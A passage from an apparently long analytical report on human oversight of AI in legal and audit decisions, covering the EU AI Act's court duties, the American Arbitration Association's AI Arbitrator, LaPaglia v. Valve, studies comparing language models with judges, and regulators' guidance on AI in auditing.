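| Human oversight | Designs the program so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns competent people with the training and authority to do so |
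| People affected | Supplies instructions for use | Tells people about the program and explains its role on request |
| Faults | Corrects the program | Monitors it and reports risks and incidents |

The developer's duties, some of which are listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also include a CE mark, the label on toys and electrical goods that shows they comply with EU rules. The developer of a court tool carries out the assessment itself. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, biometric systems are currently the only use in Annex III that involves outside assessment bodies. The company that profits from the program therefore classifies it, assesses it and declares it compliant. This is a weak separation of roles for software that may draft judgments, although a national authority can inspect it later. A court could compensate by having someone other than the developer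 test the program on a few hundred old cases before it signs the contract.

Before first using the program, the court must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the court will use the program, who may be affected and how they could be harmed, who will oversee the program, and what the court will do if something goes wrong. The same duty applies to other public bodies and to lenders that use AI to score customers. The 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of a data protection assessment and require the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire. That saves work, but a court that fills in a standard form could overlook problems particular to its own cases. A useful assessment of the deposit program would cover, for example, the fact that many tenants have no lawyer and submit photographs instead of documents, and whether the program can read those photographs.

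This division of duties fits a court that has bought a legal tool. A judge may instead paste the papers into a general chatbot whose developer did not intend it to apply law to facts. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The court could then have the developer's duties as well as its own, and few courts could meet them. The original developer must normally help with documents and technical access, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough to leave the court without that help, which is a strong reason for courts to forbid such use until they have a suitable tool.

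### Logs that outlast the appeal

High-risk systems must allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, the court must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the program's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

Keeping logs for six months is too short for litigation. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. If a tenant appeals in the seventh month, the court could already have lawfully deleted the log. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" give judges a good basis for a longer period, and a court could keep each log until no further appeal is possible.

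Logging also does not guarantee an adequate record of the decision. A log may show that the program produced a draft at 10.14 and the judge signed at 10.19, but not include the draft itself. If the file ran to 300 pages, those times would still be useful on appeal, because they would show that the judge had only five minutes to check the draft against it.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

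Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court, as the user of the system, must provide the explanation.

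This goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions in which a human takes part. A tenant who loses her claim could ask what the program contributed even if the judge read every page. She might learn that the program's proposed paragraph about kitchen damage was based on the inventory for another flat. If she had only the judge's signed reasons, she would see just the finding that the kitchen was damaged.

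According to an analysis hosted by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 may add little because the GDPR already provides a similar right and the article covers only high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that people cannot use Article 86 where EU law provides otherwise, and that EU or national law can restrict it. The limit to high-risk systems seems the more serious problem. If the developer, a company with which the tenant has no contract, has classified the program as a preparatory tool, she has no right under Article 86 to ask the court about it.

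The taxi applicant would probably not have the right either. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems that are not high-risk but can still be biased. She could still rely on the GDPR if the licensing official followed the "high risk" score almost every time.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, a court using an AI tool would at least have to tell the tenant which documents the program read and what it proposed. A general statement that the court uses AI to support efficient case management would give her nothing she could use in an appeal.

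### A delay until December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including court software and credit scoring, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, the duties on logging, oversight and impact assessment do not apply to these tools.

The high-risk duties do not initially apply to a program put on the market before December 2027, unless its developer significantly changes its design. This exemption also covers further copies sold after that date. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged. Tools that only private arbitration bodies use have no such deadline, so an unchanged one could stay exempt indefinitely. However, developers often update language models, and a significant change ends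 the exemption.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. The page *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A court could argue that it has no high-risk system before then, and a litigant could answer that Article 86 only requires the system to be listed in Annex III. People would be unwise to rely on the right until judges settle the point.

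### Can these duties make review possible?

The best argument for the Act is that it deals with obstacles a litigant cannot overcome alone, such as not knowing that a program took part. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of the duties of users of high-risk systems, courts must tell people when they are subject to AI-assisted decisions. A tenant who gets this notice can ask for an explanation, compare it with her file and appeal. Without the notice, she could only suspect from the style of the judgment that a program was involved, as Tom Elsbury did with HMRC's letters.

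The Act also offers a way to correct a faulty system, which the tribunal appeals against Robodebt did not. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. If the deposit program regularly misreads inventories, the authority can require the developer to correct it for every court that uses it. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the same authority. These bodies cannot change the tenant's judgment, so she still has to appeal, but other tenants would benefit from her complaint.

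All of this is much less useful if the human overseer does not notice errors. The Act requires developers to design systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and it requires courts to choose competent overseers, but it does not require anyone to measure how many faulty drafts they catch. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that organisations point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what should trigger an intervention, who has authority to decide, and where a problem goes next.

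Those records would show that a court has organised its oversight, but not that the oversight works. A judge might appear on the chart, complete the training and still sign every draft within five minutes. As with US agencies, a simple first check is to count how often judges depart from the program's output. A low count might only mean that the program is very accurate, however, and a ministry could use individual judges' figures to put pressure on them. A better test would be to plant one serious error in the draft for each of 20 closed cases and ask judges to review the drafts under normal time limits. If they missed the error in 12 of the 20, the court would have to give them more time or stop using the drafts.

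## The AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association

Companies that take a dispute to arbitration mostly give up the right to appeal, which allowed the Fifth Circuit to cancel the Mississippi injunction. In return, they hope for a quicker and cheaper decision. They agree to let a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, settle the dispute, and a court then enforces the decision, called an award, without retrying the case. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926, administers such cases. In November 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator", which analyses both sides' documents and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to sign. Sinnott, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, writes that no major arbitration body had offered this option before.

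At first the tool handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without having to assess witnesses' honesty. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the developers trained it on the Association's own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500. The consultancy McKinsey helped build the tool.

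On the website of ACR-GNY (2025), a New York group for dispute resolution professionals, Nancy Greenwald wondered what such a program could learn, since awards rarely contain detailed findings of fact and law. A model trained on results alone would learn what arbitrators tend to award but not why. The experts' labels may supply some of the missing reasons.

### From filing to award

Suppose a subcontractor fitted windows in an office building, and the main contractor refuses to pay her final $18,000 bill because he says the windows leak. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she files her claim online with a short account of the dispute and pays $2,500, which covers the Association's costs and the human arbitrator's fee. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses, she gets the $2,500 back, and the case moves to the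 Association's ordinary procedure if their contract provides for arbitration there.

If he agrees, she has ten business days to submit her evidence and arguments, he has ten to respond, and she has ten more to reply. The program breaks each submission down into claims, evidence and legal arguments and prompts the party who filed it to check that the breakdown is accurate. Both sides can then comment on its summaries of the whole case.

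According to Dechert, the program also chooses the human arbitrator from the Association's list after checking for conflicts of interest. The arbitrator reviews the program's account and analysis of the key issues, then receives a draft award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

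The tool's web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, explains who sees which of the program's outputs.

| The program's output | The parties | The human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | Confirm or correct them | Works from the confirmed version |
| Summaries of the case as a whole, with a timeline | Comment on them | Reads them with the comments |
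| Analysis of the key issues | Do not see it | Reviews it and gives feedback |
| Draft award | Do not see it | Approves, edits or rewrites it |

The parties, who know the documents best, check the summaries before anyone decides the case. This is a better safeguard than any in the earlier cases. If the taxi applicant had been shown the summary of her case, she would have noticed at once that the second letter was missing. The lawyers in Mississippi saw the false statements only after the judge had issued the order.

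However, their check ends before the program begins its analysis. The program might summarise an inspector's report correctly and then attribute a leak to the windows when the inspector had traced it to the wall. The subcontractor would learn of this only from the signed award, and only if its brief reasons mentioned the report. She could then ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the rules forbid the arbitrator to reopen the decision itself.

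After the summaries, the process therefore depends on the arbitrator who signs the decision. The Association states on its web page that its tool "does not make case decisions on its own", but under the rules the parties consent to have the tool make a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews. These descriptions are consistent only if the arbitrator decides the case again. In the first version of the rules, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the arbitrator's role was "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the decision. The Association added "revising as needed" in February 2026.

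The rules also require the arbitrator to be diligent, but they do not require anyone to open the exhibits or to form a view before reading the draft. The arbitrator has at most a working week between the parties' last comments and the award, which is a good reason to start from the draft. Steven Skulnik, another commenter at ACR-GNY, called the human arbitrator's diligence "crucial".

### Use and results in 2026

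The Association has since opened the tool to commercial disputes, but still only to two-party cases decided on documents alone. It has also added a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding forecast of how its case might end. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the Association expects to expand to consumer and employment cases eventually.

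The American Arbitration Association claims that the tool resolves cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent, and it describes similar figures as "early results". But its leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025), from 8 October 2025, already advertised savings of about this size almost a month before the launch. The figures may come from the Association's trial with some of its arbitrators, or they may be estimates.

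The Association also told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. Its own deadlines make that difficult, because a case finishes in 45 days only if the parties file early. If the contractor takes the full ten days to agree, both sides use all their time for submissions, and the arbitrator uses all five days, the case lasts nine weeks, not counting the time for comments.

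The tool's page does not include the number of awards behind these figures or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed. That share would be more useful than the savings, because it is the simplest evidence of how much the human arbitrator adds.

### When a court can set an award aside

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a court may set an award aside only if the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted, committed misconduct or was biased. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, so an ordinary mistake of law or fact is not enough to set an award aside. Horton doubts that a single hallucinated citation would be enough.

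An arbitration award can stand despite a clear factual error. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about an arbitrator who ordered a company to pay legal fees. The arbitrator included fees for settled counterclaims, which the parties had agreed to bear themselves. The judges accepted that this mistake had determined the outcome on that issue, but they upheld the award because the overlooked fact was not obvious enough to meet their test. If the subcontractor lost because of a misread inspection report, a court would probably uphold that award too.

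Arbitration is a hard test for AI because the first decision is nearly always final, so the checks have to work before the arbitrator signs. In the other cases, some body could review the merits again, even if the review took years or favored the agency.

The Association's promise to keep the arbitration and the award confidential makes a challenge even harder, because a later party cannot find out whether the program has misread inspection reports before. The parties also agree never to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff to testify, so the subcontractor could not question her arbitrator under oath about whether he had opened the report. In the humanities grants case, such questioning revealed that nobody had read the applications.

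A party can request copies of the case documents stored on the platform, but the Association decides which of them are privileged or confidential. If the Association withholds the draft award, the party cannot compare it with the signed one. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it may have exceeded the powers the parties granted, which is one of the few grounds a court would consider for overturning an award. The best evidence of this would be in the Association's files.

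The usual defense is that the parties agreed to this. Both must opt in to the AI process, even if they had already agreed to arbitrate, and two construction firms can weigh the risks for themselves. Consent would be a weaker defense if the tool were extended to consumer and employment disputes, where one side writes the contract and the other often signs without reading it.

The parties' consent may not be enough to allow arbitration without a human. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award might not be legally enforceable if no human signed off on it. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who sell a rival product called Arbitrus, are more confident. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, they say that it automates the whole process, performs as well as human arbitrators and benefits from the "permissive" Federal Arbitration Act.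 No court has yet settled the question Schmitz raises.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first known attempt to have a court cancel an award because of AI came from an ordinary arbitration, before the Association launched its tool. John LaPaglia, a consumer, had brought antitrust and warranty claims against Valve, which runs the PC game marketplace Steam. The Association administered the case, and the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, received the final written arguments on 23 December 2024. He issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour on 7 January, the day he was due to leave on holiday, according to Esports Legal News (2025).

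In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI and so exceeded his powers. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the petition alleged that Saydah had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before his trip. It also cited statements in the award about the gaming platform Roblox, cloud partnerships between Sony and Microsoft, and competition in China that LaPaglia said nobody had put in evidence.

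The unsupported statements are the strongest part of the petition. An arbitrator who decides on facts that neither side had a chance to answer has denied both a proper hearing in Fuller's sense, whether the facts came from ChatGPT or from his own reading. The timing proves little, since an experienced lawyer can write 29 pages in two weeks. The weakest evidence, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), is that a law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the paragraph on Roblox and got the answer that the wording suggested AI. Judge Bezuidenhout's experience in South Africa shows that such confirmations are unreliable.

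No court has ruled on the allegation. Valve argued that the federal court had no jurisdiction, and in December 2025 the judge agreed and dismissed the petition. The petition involved no question of federal law, and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 required for a federal case between citizens of different states. The subcontractor with the $18,000 claim would face the same obstacle and would probably have to go to state court. The small disputes that suit the AI Arbitrator are therefore the least likely to produce a federal ruling on how much an arbitrator may delegate.

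State legislators may settle the point first. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. A ban on delegation is narrower, but someone would have to prove that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. LaPaglia's petition shows how hard that is without seeing how the arbitrator worked.

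### One organisation in most of the roles

The Association developed the tool with McKinsey and now promotes it. The Association also wrote the rules, and only it may interpret them. It keeps the list of arbitrators, trains those who use the tool, runs the program that picks an arbitrator for each case, and receives the fee. Its own AI Governance Committee oversees the technology.

Some of this is normal, since arbitration bodies have long written rules, kept lists of arbitrators and administered cases. The Association would also lose business if companies stopped believing it was neutral. The arbitrator must disclose any connection with the parties. If a party objects to the arbitrator for bias or lack of diligence, the rules provide for a replacement, although the same program chooses the next person.

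The body that appoints the arbitrator now also supplies most of the draft. An arbitrator who rewrites it is also criticizing a product that the Association wants to sell to other industries. She may hope for more appointments, and the rules do not explain how the program chooses among suitable people. Arbitrators cannot check whether it passes over those who often disagree with its drafts, though nothing suggests that it does.

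The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes the human role as "central" and makes the human arbitrator responsible for the final award. But the arbitrator has hardly any forum, in Bovens's sense, to answer to. Courts do not normally review the reasons, the parties cannot ask questions afterwards, and the rules protect both the arbitrator and the Association from claims for damages.

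An outside body, such as a university, could test the arrangement without exposing anyone's secrets. It could take 100 closed cases, remove the names, and give the original submissions to two arbitrators who have not seen the program's work. Suppose these two disagree about who should win in 15 cases, while the arbitrators who signed the awards departed from the draft's result in only one. Either the program is better than human arbitrators or the signers were deferring to it. A panel could then read the disputed files to determine which, much as the judges in Volokh's blind contest would. The second arbitrator is needed to distinguish the program's influence from normal disagreement between people.

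### How language models decide legal cases

Nobody has published such a test of the Association's tool, but researchers have compared general language models with judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with a language model an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Comparing the decisions across versions shows which of these features affected them.

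Precedent strongly affected the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the professional judges. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

Their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, compared a newer model, GPT-5, with 61 federal judges. In the test case, as legal blogger Lawtee describes it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger is injured while a friend is driving him, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law gave a firm rule or a looser standard. A firm rule might apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might apply the law of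 the state most closely connected with the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, as Posner explained in an April 2026 lecture (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

A perfect score on one short problem is weak evidence of how a language model would handle a construction file with 200 exhibits, but it does show that language models can apply a rule reliably. Posner and Saran nonetheless think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. They argue, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They add that GPT decided nearly as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

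That last conclusion is premature. The judges may differ from the students because experience has taught them when a rule gives a bad result, or because years on the bench have made them less careful about precedent. It is also troubling if the result of a war crimes case depends on how likeable the defendant seems. The experiments measure the difference between judges and models but don't show who is right.

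The subcontractor's case shows what strict rule-following can leave out. Suppose her contract requires written notice of extra work within seven days. She gave notice on the ninth day, but the contractor had stood beside her while she did the work and told her to carry on. A strict reader of the notice clause would refuse her the $6,000. A human arbitrator might think that unfair and look for a way around the clause. The law often provides one, because a party can lose the right to insist on a term by acting as if it did not matter. A good formalist would apply that rule too. The models do worst where the law has no such rule or nobody has argued it. Many companies would accept a strict reading even then, because they agreed their prices based on the contract as written.

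Newer studies cover more models and more kinds of question. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 judgements about whether conduct was reasonable, a test that much of the law relies on. The models broadly agreed with people, but their answers varied less, and they occasionally turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule. They also favoured the government and corporations more than people did. That may matter little in a dispute between two building firms, but it would matter a great deal in one between a company and a customer or employee.

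*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise found much more disagreement between people than between models. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, which compared models with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases, found that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Less variation means that a claimant's outcome depends less on which arbitrator she gets. But if the shared answer is wrong, it is wrong in every case, and because awards are private, only the Association could notice the pattern.

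*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, from Vanderbilt Law School, describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. The researchers asked whether a company should break a contract when it receives a better offer and can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. The systems were giving advice rather than adjudicating, but the results suggest that choosing a model can also mean choosing a view of what a contract is for. The parties to an AI-led arbitration consent to the tool, but a later version might favour a different view.

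Fluent writing can also hide poor legal reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the examiners found "cardinal errors" in the written judgments. One examiner warned that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Models have improved since and may no longer make the same errors, but the warning still applies to an arbitrator who has five days to review a polished draft.

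### Cheap decisions and lost review

Without an AI-led arbitration, the subcontractor might go to ordinary arbitration, which is almost as hard to challenge, or write off the $18,000. She probably wouldn't get a careful judge whose decision could be appealed. If the 35 to 45 per cent saving refers to the Association's fee, she saves roughly $1,350 to $2,050 on a case that would otherwise cost her $3,850 to $4,550. A fixed price and a decision within about two months may be worth more to a small firm than the saving.

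Keeping a human arbitrator does not seem to be what makes arbitration expensive. The Association's $2,500 fee includes the arbitrator's pay, while Gandall and colleagues advertise a flat $10,000 for Arbitrus, which has no human arbitrator, though their price may be for larger disputes. The Association's lower fee therefore leaves room for a little more human work. Arbitrators could write down a provisional result before they see the AI's draft, and the parties could have two days to point out evidence the draft misread. Losing parties would try to reargue the whole case, so the arbitrator would need to ignore comments about anything other than misread evidence.

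Posner accepts that the law leaves some cases finely balanced, and said in his lecture that in those cases he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can argue about a court's decision in an appeal or in the next case, but they can do neither in a private arbitration, whether a human or an AI decides. The human signature is therefore worth less there than he suggests, unless the arbitrator has worked through the file.

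The rules let the parties keep the low price without giving up review, by agreeing at the start of a case that the award will be advisory only. The subcontractor and the contractor would then get a reasoned opinion for $2,500, and either could still go to court. Many disputes would probably settle this way, with both sides signing the settlement after seeing the result. Meliniotis thinks courts should enforce settlements of that kind. But a contractor who only wants to delay payment could ignore the opinion, so a firm that needs its money by the end of the month may still prefer a binding award.

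## AI in the audit of company accounts

An investor who relies on a company's accounts cannot appeal against the auditor's opinion of them. Because there is no losing party to look for mistakes, an audit depends on the other two safeguards. Audit firms divide the work among people who check one another, and they keep a file that an outsider can examine later. AI tools now do part of this work and can also check it. If the checking tool makes the same mistakes as the tool that did the work, a firm can lose much of the benefit of separating roles, even if it keeps every role on its organisation chart.

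### From evidence to a signed opinion

Suppose a company installs lifts under 2,040 contracts. Its managers want to report high revenue, and the auditor has to decide whether the figure is fair. The engagement team, the auditors who work on this client, reads a sample of the contracts and compares their terms with the amounts and dates in the accounts. If a customer only has to pay after a safety inspection next year, the company may have recorded the revenue too early. Junior staff write up each test, and more senior staff review it.

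The responsible partner leads the team, decides whether the evidence is sufficient and answers for the opinion. Before the firm issues it, a quality reviewer examines the team's most important judgements. The reviewer is an experienced auditor who did none of the audit work but usually belongs to the same firm. The firm must also be independent of the client, so the partner may not, for example, own shares in the lift company. The client still pays the audit fee, which is a good reason to have an outside inspector.

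The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms in the United States, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects audits in the UK. The National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* explains that PCAOB inspectors look at a firm's leadership, independence, training and pay, and examine individual audits in detail. They review 50 to 60 audits a year at a Big Four firm, one of the four largest. They choose audits by risk, so an audit involving a complicated acquisition is more likely to be inspected. Investors may have relied on an audit opinion for months before an inspector reviews the audit, so inspections protect them mainly by making auditors careful in advance.

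### Journal entries, contracts and first drafts

Journal entries are the records from which a company builds its accounts. A manager who wants to inflate revenue can add a false entry in the last week of the year. Auditors used to pick out suspicious entries with simple filters, but a machine-learning tool can check every entry and flag unusual patterns. Some firms also told the PCAOB that their staff use generative AI for first drafts of memos, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*.

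Contracts are a harder test because someone has to interpret them. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes an imaginary firm with a tool that reads every contract. The tool splits each contract into numbered passages, and a language model extracts terms that may be signs of trouble. Some signs, such as a refund clause, are plain. Others need interpretation, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once, and the model assesses each of these under a separate prompt. A calculator then combines the signs into a risk score. The auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold and can see which signs raised its score.

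The case for such a tool is strong. Suppose ten of the lift company's contracts contain an unusual term that makes the revenue figure wrong. An auditor who reads 40 contracts at random has only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten. A tool that reads all 2,040 and recognises the term four times out of five will flag eight of them on average. The FRC accepts this reasoning and thinks a firm may tolerate more errors in a tool's output if the whole audit is still less likely to miss something important.

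Wrongly giving a contract a low score is the more serious error, because nobody may ever read that contract, while a wrongly high score wastes an hour of an auditor's time. The FRC's hypothetical firm doesn't review the scores one by one. It relies mainly on tests before release and tells auditors to stay alert for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly, but they would be looking for those signs mostly in contracts that it sorted correctly.

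An auditor could check the tool more directly by reading some of the contracts it rejected. If the tool selects 40 contracts and rejects 2,000, she could read 60 of the 2,000, chosen at random. She would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one bad contract if the tool had overlooked 100, but only 46 per cent if it had overlooked 20. The check would probably expose a tool that is failing badly on this client, but could easily miss one that makes occasional mistakes.

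The FRC's other example has a much stricter human check. A language model summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings and cites the passage behind each statement, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. An official who did the same would have found the second letter in the taxi applicant's file. The imaginary firm considered a more elaborate system with a lighter human check, but decided that current models were too uncertain. Reading the minutes of a dozen meetings is also much less work than reading 2,040 contracts, so firms will probably drop the full human reading first on large jobs, where the tool's mistakes are hardest to notice.

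### What the FRC found at the six largest firms

Before auditors use a tool, their firm has to confirm that it works, which the FRC calls certification. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated tools, including those without AI. All six had a certification process and tested whether a tool produced reliable results, for instance by comparing its output with the expected answer.

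The firms were less thorough in their documentation. Some had no formal policy for the certification process, and only two stated a tool's limitations in the certification documents, although others covered them in training or guidance. Some firms had never formally certified certain older tools.

Most firms recertified a tool only after it changed, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice when a change required recertification. One firm also required recertification at least every three years. Relying on someone to notice changes works tolerably for software that the firm controls, but an outside supplier can update a language model without any action by the firm. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC advises firms to monitor such updates and control whether they reach the audit tools.

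None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They counted how many teams used the more popular tools, mostly to manage licences. A firm could know, for example, that 300 teams had used a tool without knowing whether those teams found more errors in their clients' accounts. The firms gave their answers in 2024, when they used generative AI mostly for chatbots and other productivity tools. They were already planning extra certification steps for AI, so their practice may have improved since.

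When a firm releases a new tool to a few teams first, those teams often still carry out the traditional test in full, so the firm could begin comparing the two at little extra cost. Suppose that on 30 audits the traditional test finds 12 errors, and the tool finds nine of those and five others. The firm would learn that the tool finds errors the traditional test misses, but cannot yet replace it. It could then check whether the three errors the tool missed have anything in common.

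### Guidance and inspections in 2026

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes its March 2026 guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. Agentic tools carry out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Barbour's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (2026) reports that the FRC was not responding to faults it had found in audits. The FRC therefore acted unusually early, but its guidance draws more on foreseeable risks than on known failures.

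Some of those risks arise even when the tool works as intended. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds the leases in a set of contracts and summarises only the leases. The auditor assumes the summary covers the whole contracts and doesn't look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Certification would not catch this mistake because the tool's output is correct.

The FRC leaves most decisions, including how many errors a firm should accept, to firms' "professional judgement". There is a reasonable argument for this, since a mistake in a list of background reading matters less than one in a revenue test, and an audit never offers certainty. But the firm that sets the tolerance also saves money if reviewers spend less time on each output. The FRC could keep this flexibility while asking firms to tell inspectors the error rate they chose and the rate they observed. It has warned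 that accountability for audit quality stays with "people", as Hinks (2026) reported in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*.

The American regulator, the PCAOB, has moved more slowly. One of its board members, Christina Ho, said in November 2025 that it had fallen behind and that firms needed guidance on validating and documenting AI (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025)). Many of the firms and others who commented on its priorities in 2026 also asked for clear guidance, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists a continuing research project on technology and plans for staff guidance on the use of what it calls "super intelligence" by auditors and the companies they audit.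 QC 1000, a new standard on how firms control the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026.

PCAOB officials mostly describe AI as useful but limited. George Botic, then acting chair, said that AI could examine whole sets of records but that relying on it too much might weaken auditors' scepticism and judgement (CFO Brew, *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*, 2025). His successor, Jim Logothetis, thinks that AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026). An official says in Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* that inspectors try to learn about a firm's AI during inspections, and that many firms have shown them new tools at the pilot stage. These demonstrations help inspectors understand the tools, although the firms choose what to show.

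Better inspection results alone cannot show that AI is improving audits, because inspectors may find fewer faults either when audits improve or when they look less hard. EY credits its own better results to a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI, though not yet the firm's newest generative tools. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility that a PCAOB with fewer staff and a less assertive board is under pressure to go easy on the largest firms. The post gives reasons to suspect this but does not prove it.

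### The documentation test

An unusually demanding rule requires auditors to keep records that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its important conclusions. The rule is older than these AI tools, but it suits them well because it is based on what a competent outsider can understand from the file.

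The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) distinguishes between what belongs in each client's file about an AI tool and what the firm can keep centrally. The firm might hold details of the model's design, its data sources and staff training materials, according to GRC Report's *AI in Audit Gets a Reality Check with FRC's New Guidance*. The audit team would record why it used the tool, which version it ran and how the output affected the audit. Caputo similarly proposes one dossier per system, but each audit also needs its own file that someone unconnected with the audit can follow.

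In the FRC's contract example, the auditors record which contracts the tool selected, the signs of risk in each and the tests they carried out. An outside reviewer can see from this why the team tested 40 contracts, but needs the scores of the other 2,000 to see why it passed over them. A spreadsheet with one row per contract would be enough. The reviewer could sort it by score, see how many contracts fell just below the threshold and read a few of them.

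A memo drafted by a language model is harder to review. Suppose the draft for the lift company states that customers take control of a lift when it passes its safety inspection, that the company counts revenue at that point, and that the treatment is therefore correct. It cites three supporting contracts but omits twelve other lifts that passed their inspections in January, after the end of the financial year. The omission makes the argument easy to follow, and a stranger who understands the memo perfectly may not realise that anything is missing.

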